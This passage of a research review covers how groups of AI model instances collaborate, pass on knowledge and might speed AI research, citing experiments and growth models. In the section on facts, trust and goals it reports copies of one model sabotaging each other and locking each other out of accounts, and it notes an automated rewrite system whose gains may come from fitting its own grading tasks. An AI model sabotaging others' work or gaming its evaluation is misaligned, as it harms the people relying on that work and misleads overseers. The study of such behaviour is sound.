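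The evidence for different starting points comes from one team of nine in each condition. Wen and colleagues also didn't test nine instances without a forum, or one instance working for 800 hours, so we can't tell how much of the success came from having nine instances and how much from letting them share.

### A follow-up in which the variety did not last

Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026) describes a larger experiment in which teams of five instances of Claude Opus 4.8 tried to train ten faults out of small models, one fault at a time. The faults included deception and sycophancy (the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong). The instances proposed about 1,600 methods. For every fault, the team's top method also improved the model on a test the instances had never seen. The methods the researchers chose for further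 testing worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours per idea but could not test and revise it. The instances found a better method for all seven faults the researchers had worked on, taking 6.4 hours on average. However, the instances' figure is the best of about 150 noisy scores, so it looks good partly by luck. Anthropic therefore treats the result as support for a workflow in which Claude finds promising methods and people refine them.

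Starting from the researchers' ideas did not help the instances either. Thirty runs that began from a human idea did about as well as thirty in which the instances chose their own direction. For one fault, giving in to prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, Chen and colleagues compared teams given no human idea, one idea shared by all five instances, or a different idea for each instance, with seven runs of each kind. The teams with five ideas began with more variety (1.9 bits, against 1.5 for teams with a shared idea, out of a maximum of 3), but the difference disappeared within about 20 methods. In the second half of the runs, all three kinds of team were at about 0.4 bits, and none did reliably better than the others.

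This seems to contradict the April result, and the August comparison is firmer because it repeated each condition. But published methods scored poorly on the April problem, whereas researchers had already published methods that worked for the August faults, and the instances read a shared review of them before starting. On sycophancy, 98 per cent of their proposals used the same published approach. Different starting points may matter more when the obvious approach is wrong. The human ideas in August were also specific, more like the detailed list that worked badly in April than the vague suggestions that worked well.

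Across the ten faults, scores reached about four fifths of their final value in the first quarter of a run. In a separate run, twelve instances spent a week working on a much larger model. They found their best method 80 hours before the end, and none of their next 112 submissions beat it. More novelty sometimes raised scores. When Chen and colleagues accepted only proposals that another model rated as surprising, the sycophancy team got a higher score, but its method did worse in an independent audit.

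When they removed the forum, the team closed 17 per cent of the gap to a perfect score on sycophancy, compared with 23 per cent with the forum. This comparison used only one run of each version, and repeated runs of the same version differed by more than six percentage points.

### Searching side by side

Sharing may matter less when there are many things to find and finding one doesn't depend on finding another. Anthropic had 45 instances of its Mythos Preview model look for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects, using a shared forum. They found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Separate instances, each assigned to a particular part of the code, found 21 using 6.5 million tokens.

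The swarm found about ten flaws per million tokens, compared with three for the separate instances. But roughly half of the swarm's finds were outside the code that the separate instances had been told to search. Within that code, Anthropic considers the efficiency of the two searches comparable, so the swarm gained mainly from choosing where to look. The swarm found only 12 of the separate instances' 21 flaws, although it found roughly 130 in the same code, which suggests that many more remained. It also kept finding flaws at a steady rate throughout. A swarm of the weaker Opus 4.8 found 41 flaws, so the model mattered a great deal even in a large group.

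Instances that choose their own work can easily duplicate one another's. *Before the Pull Request* (Sarkar 2026) reports that coding agents did work a teammate was also doing 78 per cent of the time. When the agents used a shared log to record what they were working on, duplication fell to zero and useful output more than tripled. Such a log can prevent duplicated work, but it can't give a population new ideas.

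### Building one thing together

Software projects are harder to divide among instances because each part has to work with the others. Anthropic had swarms of 10 to 80 instances spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game. Each instance submitted its changes for merging into a common version. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the share of changes that were merged fell steeply as the swarm grew. At 80 instances, the Sonnet swarm submitted 876 changes and the Opus swarm submitted 980, but most were never merged, often because they conflicted with one another.

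Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but mainly because each instance kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 merged most of its changes while working on shared files. Assigning roles or making one instance chief executive made little difference. All the games were bad and had baffling interfaces, so a high share of merged changes is weak evidence of a good result.

Commercial coding tools already let one instance hand parts of a job to others. In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026) compared this setup with a single instance at rebuilding whole programs. On randomly chosen programs, helpers raised the pass rate on hidden tests by only 1 to 5 percentage points and cost 2.6 to 3.8 times as much. At equal cost, the single instance did as well or better.

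Helpers were more useful on hard programs. On one of them, a database tool, a single instance of GPT-5.6 Sol passed 47 per cent of the tests, and a team passed 77 per cent. But the single instance had stopped too soon. When Lyu and colleagues added an instruction to try out the original program thoroughly first, a single instance passed 75 per cent. The newer GPT-6.1 Sol passed 88 per cent alone, and helpers added two points. Much of the apparent benefit of a team therefore came from extra checking, which a better model did without being asked.

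In very long runs, of up to 20 hours on three hard programs, teams did eventually overtake single instances at the same cost, except where the team's code broke. Their advantage was clearest on a program where the single instance had put nearly all its code in one file, while the team had divided its code into separate parts.

In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) varied the number of agents building web applications from 1 to 32. Tokens per agent were lowest at around eight agents, but total tokens kept rising. These figures don't measure whether the larger teams built better applications.

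### Facts, trust and goals

Anthropic gave groups of four instances choices such as whom to hire or which property to buy. The facts that everyone knew pointed to the wrong option, so a group had to notice that one member's information mattered more than the facts they shared. With most models, the groups failed to use what only one member knew. Human groups also tend to discuss what everybody already knows. A single instance with all the facts did better, so splitting up information that would fit into one context does harm. A group makes sense when there is too much for one instance to read.

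Instances can also trust one another too much. In another test, an instance chose between options using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. The reports overlapped, so a careful reader could catch the lies. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to about 62 per cent.

An instance's goal depends partly on its instructions, so copies of one model may not share the goal that Bostrom expected would make them cooperate well. Anthropic asked three instances of one model to rewrite the same program, each in a different language, without telling them about one another. The instances mistook one another's work for deliberate obstruction and sabotaged it, for example by locking one another out of their accounts. With Mythos 5, 98 per cent of the runs ended in a truce. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6,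 most ended by force or were never settled.

### Teams on the same budget

A team may do better than one instance just because it uses more computing power. To control for this, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, gave one agent and teams of up to four the same total number of steps. They tested nine models on six kinds of task. Team members either worked separately and combined their answers at the end, reported to a coordinator, talked among themselves, or did both of the last two.

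| Task | Success of one agent | Best team, relative change | Worst team, relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | −39% | −70% |

Averaged over all tasks and arrangements, teams did 0.3 per cent worse than one agent, but the results varied enormously. In financial analysis, one agent could study a company's official filings while others looked at regulatory news and operations. In Minecraft, making an object took about three steps that had to be done in order, but teams divided them into separate jobs and used up their budget on messages.

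Kim and colleagues estimate that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds about 45 per cent of the time. That threshold is shaky because they calculated it by dividing one statistical estimate by another, and one of the two can't be distinguished from zero. In their own results, teams gained almost nothing on command-line tasks, even though a single agent succeeded only 34 per cent of the time. The broader idea that capable instances need teams less is more plausible, and the shrinking benefit of helpers in Lyu and colleagues' coding experiments supports it.

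The strongest evidence for teams comes from *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026). The instances had no assigned roles and shared a directory of notes and results. Each instance had to declare an approach different from those already taken. It could adopt another's approach only after seeing a clearly better result, and then had to keep some variation of its own. These rules resemble the arrangements that preserved variety in the human experiments and simulations.

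Park and colleagues first used 25 unfamiliar puzzle games with no instructions. Teams of five instances of Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 8.0 per cent of games, while the best of five separate instances solved 2.2 per cent. Matching the team would have taken 33 separate instances, and matching a team of three would have taken 13. The whole gain came from a few games, so these ratios are fragile. In one game, 64 separate attempts all failed, but teams of five succeeded 65 per cent of the time. Newer models solve such games easily. On two of the games where teams had done well, Park and colleagues cut each member's budget to a fifth, and the team did worse than a single instance with the same total budget.

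Another task was to pack irregular tiles into the smallest possible rectangle, where a score of 1 would mean no wasted space. The best of 20 teams of three instances scored 0.945 in three hours, beating the previous record of 0.894. The best of 60 instances working separately scored 0.883. In the winning team, one instance proposed placing each tile where it would touch the most others, but its program was too slow to help much. A second rebuilt the idea from the written description and made it fast enough to try every rotation. A third then counted contact with the rectangle's walls as well. The Greenland kayak keel developed from a clumsy first version in much the same way, over fifty years.

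Four instances of GPT-5.6 Sol also spent 96 hours working together to make the smallest program that could recognise handwritten digits with 99.4 per cent accuracy. They got it down to 1,957 bytes, compared with 3,160 for the best of four instances working separately and 2,461 for the best human solution. When one design succeeded, all four teammates adopted it within ten minutes and then improved different parts of it. Later, an instance whose version had fallen behind combined it with a teammate's work and took the lead. Converging on one design did little harm here because it could still be improved in many ways.

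However, a team of two did no better than two separate attempts on a set of command-line tasks. Park and colleagues think this is because the instances had no reliable way to tell which partial solutions were better, and so couldn't know which member to follow.

In *Fork-and-Flush*, Cai, Ziakas and colleagues (2026) ran the same agent several times on long research and engineering tasks, and the runs often got stuck at very different scores. An instance's early work fills its context and can keep it going in the same direction. To counter this, Cai and colleagues periodically started several instances from the same files but with empty conversations, let them work for a while, and continued from the best one. On 13 tasks, this did 44 per cent better than picking the best of several separate runs that used the same computing power. Lyu and colleagues also found that restarting a single instance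 with an empty context sped up its early progress.

In this method, every instance can copy the leader's work exactly without also taking on the leader's train of thought, which human groups can't do.

### Which problems gain from more instances?

*Absorbing State Phase Transitions in Multi-Agent Search* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory that helps explain these differences. It sorts problems by how much the other instances can learn from one instance's failed attempt. A wrong guess at a password gives no information about other passwords, so more instances help by making more guesses, and messages only prevent repeats. If every step depends on the result of the previous one, extra instances can't speed up the work. In other problems, one instance can rule out a whole family of ideas for all the others.

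Suppose each wrong idea leads to b further wrong ideas in every round, and a message from another instance rules out any given idea with probability q. If an instance hears from d others, its number of wrong ideas changes in each round by a factor of about

r = b(1 − q)ᵈ

The wrong ideas die out only if r is below 1, which takes 14 contacts when b = 2 and q = 5 per cent. The chance q depends on the problem. If a failure rules out only one branch of a tree, q shrinks as the instances spread over more branches, so they need more contacts. If solutions are combinations of parts, ruling out one part eliminates every combination that contains it. Longer combinations contain more parts, so q grows and fewer contacts are enough.

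Zheng and colleagues tested the theory with groups of 40 on three problems of the last kind, including finding a hidden fault in aircraft collision software. Simple programs that always shared their results behaved much as predicted. Agents running on mostly small language models fitted the theory less well. Some didn't report their results to their neighbours, and others crowded onto the same candidates.

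The security search was close to the password case, with many flaws and few connections between them, so its output could grow roughly in proportion to the work put in. Sharing helped more in the tile packing and the digit program, because instances could build on each other's partial successes. Minecraft planning was a fixed sequence, so a team added overhead and no benefit. Large software projects fall in between, because instances can write the parts separately but someone has to make them fit together.

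More instances are therefore worth using when one instance often fails, a reliable test shows which attempts are better, and each member has enough budget to make real progress alone. They add little when one instance does the job well or the work can't be divided, and they can make things worse when the group has to agree without a test. It is still unclear how large a group can get before adding instances stops helping. The teams that clearly beat separate instances on the same kind of problem had three to five members, and Anthropic did not compare its swarm of 45 with a smaller one.

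## Do groups of AI agents build up knowledge over time?

The teams that packed tiles and shrank the digit program each worked on a single problem, with the same members throughout. Knowledge accumulates only when later agents build on what earlier ones left, as Greenland's hunters did with the kayak keel. One way to test for this is to compare a chain of agents, each taking over from the last, with a single agent that has the same total time and forgets nothing. If the chain only matches the single agent, passing on knowledge has made up for each agent's limited time but added nothing more.

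### What an agent can leave behind

Notes, files, full records and further training each keep and lose different things.

| Channel | What it keeps | What it drops |
|---|---|---|
| Note or message | Conclusions the writer had reached | Observations the writer could not yet explain |
| Files and code | An exact copy that later agents can run and test | The reasons behind it, and failed attempts, unless somebody saves them |
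| Full record | Every step | Nothing, but reading it takes up context, so software usually shortens it |
| Training on old output | Skills that every later instance has from the start | Unusual output, and the source of each lesson |

Deciding what to store is a skill. *Organon* (2026) describes an agent that searches for solutions to scientific and programming problems and passes its memory to later workers. On one task, it saved the last 2,000 characters of each worker's report, then switched to the first 6,000 because the opening summary was more informative than a cut-off ending. On another, it stored each report with its measured score so that later workers could tell real gains from ideas that only sounded good. In *Hyperagents* (2026), an agent that rewrites its own code set up a memory file without being told to. In the file, it warned that the changes in generation 65 had gone too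 far and planned to combine the strengths of two earlier versions.

### Early experiments with discovery games

The first tests used reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trying actions and collecting rewards. In *Social Network Structure Shapes Innovation*, Nisioti, Mahaut and colleagues (2022) had ten such programs play a game of combining items into new ones. Each program in their system, SAPIENS, trained its own small neural network on a store of its past moves and their results, and sent samples from this store to its neighbours.

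In one task, two lines of items each ended in a modest reward, and the best reward required combining items from both, much as in the potion task. When the programs worked in pairs and occasionally visited other pairs, at least one program found the best reward in 65 per cent of trials. When they were connected only to their neighbours in a ring, the figure was 20 per cent, and fully connected groups never found it. Sharing with everyone gave each program a more varied store of items, but it also made the programs' stores alike. In another task, where one of ten paths led to the best reward, the pairs with visits again did best. In a task with only one path, sharing gave no benefit in any network.

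Larger groups did better than smaller ones when they were partially connected, but worse when everyone shared with everyone. Henrich's formula doesn't produce this reversal, because its learners gain nothing from pursuing a second approach.

In a later study from the same laboratory, *Collective Innovation in Groups of Large Language Models*, Nisioti, Risi and colleagues (2024) had six instances of GPT-3.5 play Little Alchemy 2 for 200 steps, with the others' successes and failures listed in each one's prompt. A single instance discovered no more items than a program that combined items at random. Instances in groups were slow to make items that others had already made, and they fell further behind as the lists grew. The shape of the network connecting the instances made no difference until the researchers added every discovery to the neighbours' inventories. Groups then outperformed single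 instances, and pairs whose members sometimes visited other pairs outperformed the fully connected group.

Contact therefore helped little until copying worked, which fits the human theory. But Nisioti and colleagues supplied the copying, tested a model that is now very old, and didn't check whether the game's recipes were in its training text. Colas and colleagues' sharing programs later helped language-model agents in the same game.

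### Text that drifts

Passing text along a chain of model instances can change it even when each step looks harmless. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, gave a model a text written by a person, passed the model's output to a fresh instance, and repeated this for 50 steps. They tested six models on 20 starting texts, with instructions to rephrase the text, take inspiration from it, or continue it. At each step they measured how toxic, positive, difficult and long the text was.

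For each property they fitted a line that predicts the value at the end of the chain from the value at the start:

final = I + s × initial

If s is between −1 and 1, repeated chains approach a fixed point at I/(1 − s), and the pull towards it is stronger the closer s is to zero. Suppose I = 0.6 and s = 0.25 for positivity, which runs from −1 to 1. A gloomy text at −0.4 moves to 0.5 after one chain and to about 0.73 after two. With more chains, both gloomy and cheerful texts approach 0.8.

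Every combination of model, instruction and property had a fixed point of this kind. The pull toward it was strongest for toxicity, which soon fell to almost nothing, and was stronger when the instruction gave the model more freedom. A text's difficulty often changed little in one rewriting but greatly over many.

This kind of chain loses information about its starting point and reverts to the model's habits. Perez and colleagues measured style rather than knowledge, so their results don't show how quickly facts disappear. They also used no outside test that could have corrected false statements in the text. A chain of researchers rewriting one another's speculative plans would be in a similar position.

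### What a short note leaves out

A much newer experiment, *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026), measures how much knowledge survives in a chain of notes. It uses 56 small worlds with hidden rules. One has two dials, two buttons and four lamps, and the player has to work out that certain lamps show the required dial settings. The player wins a world by reaching the last of five marks. Names are made-up words, so a model can't rely on its training. The starting position changes with every life, so a successor benefits from learning the rules but not a route. A weak model won 0.6 per cent of lives without help and 96 per cent when it had the designer's statement of the rules, which is at most 300 characters long.

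Liu compared one agent that played eight lives and remembered them all with a chain of eight agents that played one life each. Each agent in the chain read a 300-character note, played its life, and wrote a new note for the next agent. All six models learned less in the chain. For most of them, eight generations in the chain learned about as much as a single agent did in four lives. In the last four lives, GPT-6.1 Sol won 74 per cent of the time as a single agent and 57 per cent in the chain.

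To find the cause, Liu changed what the successors and the writers of notes could see. These are GPT-6.1 Sol's scores in the ten worlds where its chains lost the most:

| What each new player had | Average marks out of 5 |
|---|---|
| A note based on the previous note and one life | 1.65 |
| A note of the same length, based on the full record of all lives | 3.47 |
| The full record | 4.29 |
| Its own memory of every life | 4.24 |

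Changing players did not lower scores, since a newcomer with the full record did as well as a player who had played throughout. Most of the loss came from summarising summaries. The gap was smaller across all 56 worlds, where the scores were 3.77 for ordinary notes, 4.16 for notes based on the record and 4.41 for a single player.

The notes were good at keeping conclusions. A rule that appeared correctly in one of GPT-6.1 Sol's notes was still correct in the next note 89 per cent of the time, but a missing rule appeared in the next note only 14 per cent of the time. At those rates, ignoring wrong statements, the notes would level off at about 56 per cent of the rules, however long the chain. They actually levelled off at 50 per cent by the fifth generation, although scores were still rising at the eighth. A rule that takes several lives to work out exists at first only as puzzling observations,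 and an agent leaves those observations out if it doesn't know they matter.

Telling agents to revise the old note, or to list what was confirmed and what was still open, helped little. A note five times as long helped a great deal, probably because it had room for observations as well as conclusions. Better models had the same problem. They lost the most in harder worlds that they could only just learn, and nothing in worlds they could work out in a life or two.

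People may do better, since in the experiment that inspired Liu's, chains of human players learned unfamiliar video games about as fast as individuals with unlimited lives. But those players could pass on a route, and many of Liu's worlds take more than one life to understand. *Language and Experience* (2025) modelled the same human experiment with ten generations of artificial players. Performance rose in all eight games that the first generation had not already mastered. In two of the games, later generations sometimes did worse than earlier ones, because a message could describe only one of the possible strategies, which steered successors away from the other. Learners who can consult several predecessors, as in the cultural-evolution account, are partly protected against this.

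### Inheriting code

A program can carry a technique to agents that don't understand it, much as the archer copied his uncle's bow. In *SelfSearch* (2026), two lines of agents improved their own tools over ten generations and could read each other's records. In generation 6, one line built a text search and the other built a reader for records of earlier work. In generation 7, each line adopted the other's tool. Using the record reader showed that several short excerpts could still add up to an oversized response, so the agents limited the total size in generation 8. Research on partial connection recommends this pattern of working apart and then exchanging results, but this example describes one run and doesn't compare it with a single line.

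*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) reports a longer sequence, in which a system proposed 99 rewrites of a research agent over eight days and kept only those that raised the agent's grade on a set of tasks. Each kept rewrite became the starting point for the next attempt, so improvements accumulated. The system kept seven, and the grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, above the 0.749 scored by an agent that people had designed. Two repeat runs kept only two and four rewrites. Because the system chose rewrites by this same grade, part of the rise may come from fitting those tasks.

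Improvement over generations need not come from inheritance, however. *AgentGA* (2026) measured the effect of inheritance separately on a set of competitions. An agent working in one long conversation beat 61 per cent of human entrants on average. Repeated fresh starts, keeping only the best result, raised this to 66 per cent, or 67 per cent when given their full budget. Letting new agents inherit the files of earlier ones raised it to 71 per cent. Inheritance itself therefore added perhaps four or five points, though this is the least certain of the gains.

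An agent can also inherit more skill at its tasks without inheriting a better method of improvement, as *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of self-improving systems, points out. It may then be no better at producing descendants of its own, and progress would continue without speeding up.

### Training the next model

Zhuang (2025), in *The Ratchet Effect in Silico*, tested inheritance through training. Small models from different developers worked on mathematics and science problems. A solution went into a shared store only if every other model judged it correct. The models then trained on the stored solutions and began another round.

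Average scores on four tests rose by 9 to 19 points, depending on the model. The best method for a model learning alone achieved between two fifths and four fifths of that gain, so learning as a group helped, but by less than the full amount. Mixed groups also improved faster than groups of similar models.

Checking the solutions mattered most. The full system averaged 54.8 across the models, but only 37.8 without the check. The models had started at 41.5, so training on unchecked solutions made them worse. Zhuang used problems with clear answers, which suit unanimous checking. On open questions, models that share misconceptions could all approve the same error, and later models would learn it.

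### A world with births and deaths

Human culture has to outlast the people who made it, but few AI experiments have agents that die. In *TerraLingua* (2026), researchers at Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin put 20 language-model agents on a grid where they had to find food, could reproduce, and died after at most 100 steps. Agents could leave texts, called artefacts, for others to read, rewrite or destroy. The researchers ran eight versions of the world five times each, for up to 3,000 steps, and used another model to trace from the logs which artefacts built on earlier ones.

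| Version | Steps the population survived | Artefacts per agent |
|---|---|---|
| Standard: scarce food, light guidance | 1,671 | 5.3 |
| Instructions urging creativity | 108 | 9.6 |
| No guidance beyond the physical rules | 1,590 | 2.3 |
| Memory of 20 steps instead of one | 755 | 2.8 |
| Plentiful food and 20-step memory | 419 | 3.7 |
| Artefacts that nobody can read | 2,251 | 3.3 |

In the standard world, notes about first meetings led to proposals for cooperation, then to a protocol for sharing energy and a detailed master plan. The longest line of descent averaged 175 artefacts in the standard world and 102 when food was plentiful. When agents could not read artefacts, the lines stayed short. Agents urged to be creative wrote a lot, hardly looked for food, and died out.

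The researchers conclude that cumulative development requires a balance of survival pressure, limits on how much each agent must take in, and shared artefacts, and that scale, intelligence or creativity alone is not enough. Their evidence on creativity is good, but every version started with 20 agents running on the same model, so the experiment did not test scale or intelligence. The comparison of 175 with 102 is also weaker than it looks, because the well-fed populations lasted only a quarter as long and their lines of descent grew more than twice as fast per step.

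It is also unclear whether what accumulated was knowledge. Only about 0.4 per cent of artefacts in the standard world received a medium or high score for novelty, so a line of 175 may consist mostly of small rewordings. The populations that survived longest could not read artefacts, which the researchers attribute to the agents having less to process. If the shared texts had helped agents survive as the kayak helped the Inughuit, the populations that could read them should have outlived the others.

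### Millions of agents without a memory

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, comes closest to a test of the effect of numbers alone. In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) studied the network when it had about 2.6 million registered agents. The average content of posts settled quickly, while individual posts remained varied. Agents hardly adapted to feedback or to the agents they talked with, and no lasting leaders or shared reference points emerged.

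*What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026) offers a simple explanation for why Moltbook's agents failed to build on one another's posts. The software running the agents puts posts into an agent's context temporarily but does not save them to its memory, so the agent reads the site at each visit as if for the first time. In Henrich's terms, there were a huge number of agents, but the effective population size was close to one. Moltbook's agents had no common problem to solve, so their failure is little evidence about how a research team that keeps its records would do. It does show that contact between agents does not produce social learning if they don't retain what they read.

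### How the results compare with the human theory

Hemmatian and colleagues find that groups of AI agents mostly show the same patterns as human groups. Moderately sparse networks do better than very sparse or very dense ones. Larger groups do better, but with diminishing returns, and they are harder to coordinate. Agents with no individual bias can also settle on a strong shared bias just by interacting, which has no known human counterpart.

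The bigger difference between AI agents and the learners in Henrich's model is in what they lose when copying. Henrich's learners lose skill, whereas Liu's agents passed on a finished rule well but lost the evidence that someone might have used to derive the next one. Extra learners can make up for lost skill, but they can't recover observations that nobody kept. Keeping the full record would address that loss more directly than adding instances, and storage costs little compared with running more instances.

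These worlds are small, and in most of them the researchers decided in advance what there was to find. Liu's rules fit into a few lines, and Little Alchemy 2 has a fixed list of elements. A chain of agents can at best find the designer's answer, so these games can measure how well agents inherit knowledge from earlier agents, but not whether they would build something a single agent couldn't. The experiments with code have no such limit, but they lasted days and included only a handful of successful steps.

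AI groups may lose variety over longer periods. Hemmatian and colleagues describe research in which AI-only groups began with more varied ideas than mixed groups of people and AI, but lost that variety over successive generations. The mixed groups overtook them because the people kept adding new material while the AI preserved what was already there.

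## How much faster would progress go with very many copies?

Experiments with teams of instances have been small, so forecasts of what a million instances could do rely on economists' long-standing research on how the supply of new ideas depends on the number of people looking for them.

### Population and technology

*Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer 1993) starts from the fact that ideas are nonrival, meaning that one person's use of an idea leaves no less of it for others. If each person has the same small chance of inventing something useful, a population twice as large will improve its technology twice as fast. Kremer also assumes, following Malthus, that better technology feeds more people instead of making them richer. Population then grows at the same rate as technology, so its growth rate is proportional to its size.

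DeLong (1998) gives population figures that can test this. From 1500 to 1750 the world's population rose from 425 million to 720 million, or about 0.2 per cent a year. From 1850 to 1900 it rose from 1.2 billion to 1.8 billion, or about 0.8 per cent a year. Population was nearly three times as large in the second period and grew almost four times as fast. But the fit is rough, since growth in the first thousand years AD was only about a third as fast as in the previous thousand, when there were fewer people. The pattern also ended in the twentieth century, as richer families had fewer children.

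Kremer also compared regions that lost contact with one another when the sea rose after the last ice age. By 1500, Eurasia and Africa, which together had started with the most people, had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia, and then Tasmania. These are only a few cases, and the regions also differed in their crops and animals.

AI copies could go through a similar cycle. More efficient software lets the same computers run more copies, much as better farming let the same land feed more people, and those copies can improve the software further. Since new copies don't have to be born or grow up, each cycle could be very short. But Kremer's simplest model doesn't account for the possibility that researchers duplicate one another's work or that new ideas become harder to find.

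### The parallelisation penalty

The economist Charles Jones put both obstacles into an equation in the 1990s, and people who forecast AI progress still use it. In the notation of Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, but with research effort as a single quantity R, it is

Ȧ = θ A^φ R^λ

Here A is the existing stock of ideas, which for AI usually means how efficiently software turns computing power into capability. Ȧ is the rate at which A grows, and θ is a constant. The exponent φ (phi) describes how existing ideas affect the search for new ones. If φ is below 1, each improvement of, say, 10 per cent takes more work than the last.

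The exponent λ (lambda) describes what happens when more researchers work at the same time. If λ is 1, twice the effort produces twice the progress. If it is lower, there is a parallelisation penalty, which economists also call "stepping on toes". *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) explains it as parallel effort duplicating itself. The size of the penalty makes an enormous difference when effort increases a lot:

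| λ | Progress with 2 times the effort | With 1,000 times | With 1,000,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.75 | 1.7 | 178 | 31,600 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 32 | 1,000 |
| 0.25 | 1.2 | 5.6 | 32 |

These gains occur when effort first increases, and they don't last. Suppose λ and φ are both 0.5 and effort rises a thousandfold and then stays constant. Progress is 32 times as fast at first, but every fourfold improvement in the software halves its growth rate. By the time the software is 1,000 times better, the growth rate is back to its original level. The software reaches that point about 3.6 times as fast as it would have at the original growth rate.

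### A logarithm or a power law?

In Henrich's formula, progress rises with the logarithm of the population, while in Jones's equation it rises with a power of research effort. When a population grows from a million to a billion, the rate of improvement almost doubles under Henrich's formula but increases 32-fold under Jones's equation with λ = 0.5.

Henrich's formula describes a single skill, for which only the best attempt counts. Jones's equation covers all the new ideas that a field or economy produces, and ideas about different problems add up.

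Suppose a million instances all work on one skill, with α = 7 and β = 1 as before. Henrich's formula gives a gain of 7.4 per round. If they instead split into 1,000 groups of 1,000, each working on a different skill, each skill gains only 0.5 per round, but 1,000 skills improve at once. The return on extra instances therefore depends heavily on how many separate problems are worth working on. A large λ is plausible for work like searching for security flaws, and less plausible for a field in which everyone is waiting for the same breakthrough.

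### Ideas that become harder to find

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured research productivity in several industries, products and firms. They treated growth as the number of researchers multiplied by each researcher's productivity. Computer chips kept doubling in density, but by the end of the study period each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Everywhere they looked, keeping up the same growth took more and more researchers. According to the blog Nintil, Böeing and Hünermund (2020) later applied the method outside the United States and reached a similar conclusion.

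The economist Brad DeLong, in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, questions whether "harder" is the right word. Bloom and colleagues call research productivity constant only if a fixed number of researchers can sustain the same percentage growth every year, and DeLong asks why that should be the benchmark. A fixed team that adds the same absolute amount each year is, in one sense, as productive as ever, even though percentage growth falls.

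This matters for AI because falling productivity in Bloom and colleagues' sense doesn't rule out accelerating progress. If chip density doubled every two years for forty years, it rose about a millionfold while the number of researchers rose 18-fold. Density doubled nearly five times for each doubling of researchers. That is a large gain for the added researchers, though chip makers also spent far more on factories and equipment.

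### When the researchers are software

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), 22 researchers, some from OpenAI and Anthropic, consider what would happen if AI did all the work of AI research. They estimate that one leading developer's computers could then support a workforce equivalent to at least millions of top human researchers, whereas such companies now employ thousands.

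The number of instances would also grow as the software improved. If the chips stay the same and the software becomes twice as efficient, the developer can run twice as many instances. R then rises in proportion to A, and Jones's equation gives a growth rate for A proportional to

A^(λ + φ − 1)

Progress accelerates if λ + φ is greater than 1. Forecasters usually write this condition as r > 1, where r = λ/(1 − φ). When growth is steady, r equals the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of R, so researchers can estimate it from past data without knowing λ and φ separately.

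Chan and colleagues report that Anson Ho of the research organisation Epoch AI and Parker Whitfill estimated r for three subfields of AI research, with central values between 1.2 and 1.9. If r stayed at those levels and nothing else slowed progress, AI would be advancing ten times as fast within about a year and a half. Chan and colleagues stress that the data are limited and the models simplified.

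The historical estimates of r may also be too high for copies. They come from human researchers, so they already reflect how much people duplicate one another's work. If copies duplicate one another's work more than people do, their λ is lower and so is r. At r = 1.2, a λ about a sixth lower than the human one would be enough to stop the acceleration. At r = 1.9, λ would have to be lower by nearly half.

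Similarity could lower λ by that much in some kinds of work. In the earlier example of a search with a reliable test, the quality of instances' attempts was correlated at 0.5. On the same assumptions, the best of a million attempts is about as good as the best of 2,000 independent ones. Since 2,000 is roughly a million to the power of 0.55, a similar correlation throughout research would reduce λ by about 45 per cent and bring r down to between 0.7 and 1.0. At a correlation of 0.8, a million attempts would be equivalent to only about 40 independent ones. Chen measured a correlation of 0.80 between one model's errors on repeated attempts, but errors on test questions may be a poor guide to the quality of research ideas.

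This calculation is pessimistic in two ways. It assumes that all instances search for the same thing, although a developer could divide the work. It also counts better software only as a source of more instances, but software can also make each instance faster or more capable, and duplication doesn't reduce those gains.

### What forecasts assume about copies

In the scenario *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, a fictional company runs 200,000 copies of a superhuman programmer, equivalent to 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times human speed, but its algorithmic progress becomes only four times as fast. If the company would otherwise have had 1,000 of the best human programmers, a figure chosen here for illustration, its programming effort has grown 1,500-fold, which implies that progress scales with effort raised to the power of about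 0.2. The scenario attributes the small gain to bottlenecks and diminishing returns to programming. *TastyBench*, a proposed test of research judgement, notes that the *AI 2027* team expected limited hardware and delays to cause sharply diminishing returns unless AI also became better at choosing experiments.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, forecasts research effort more than the progress it would produce. Its conservative scenario assumes that training runs can't get any larger and that better software doesn't speed up its own improvement. AI research effort still grows fivefold a year for a decade, or about ten millionfold in total. That increase would make progress about 3,200 times as fast if λ were 0.5, and 56 times as fast if it were 0.25. In the aggressive scenario, effort grows 25-fold a year.

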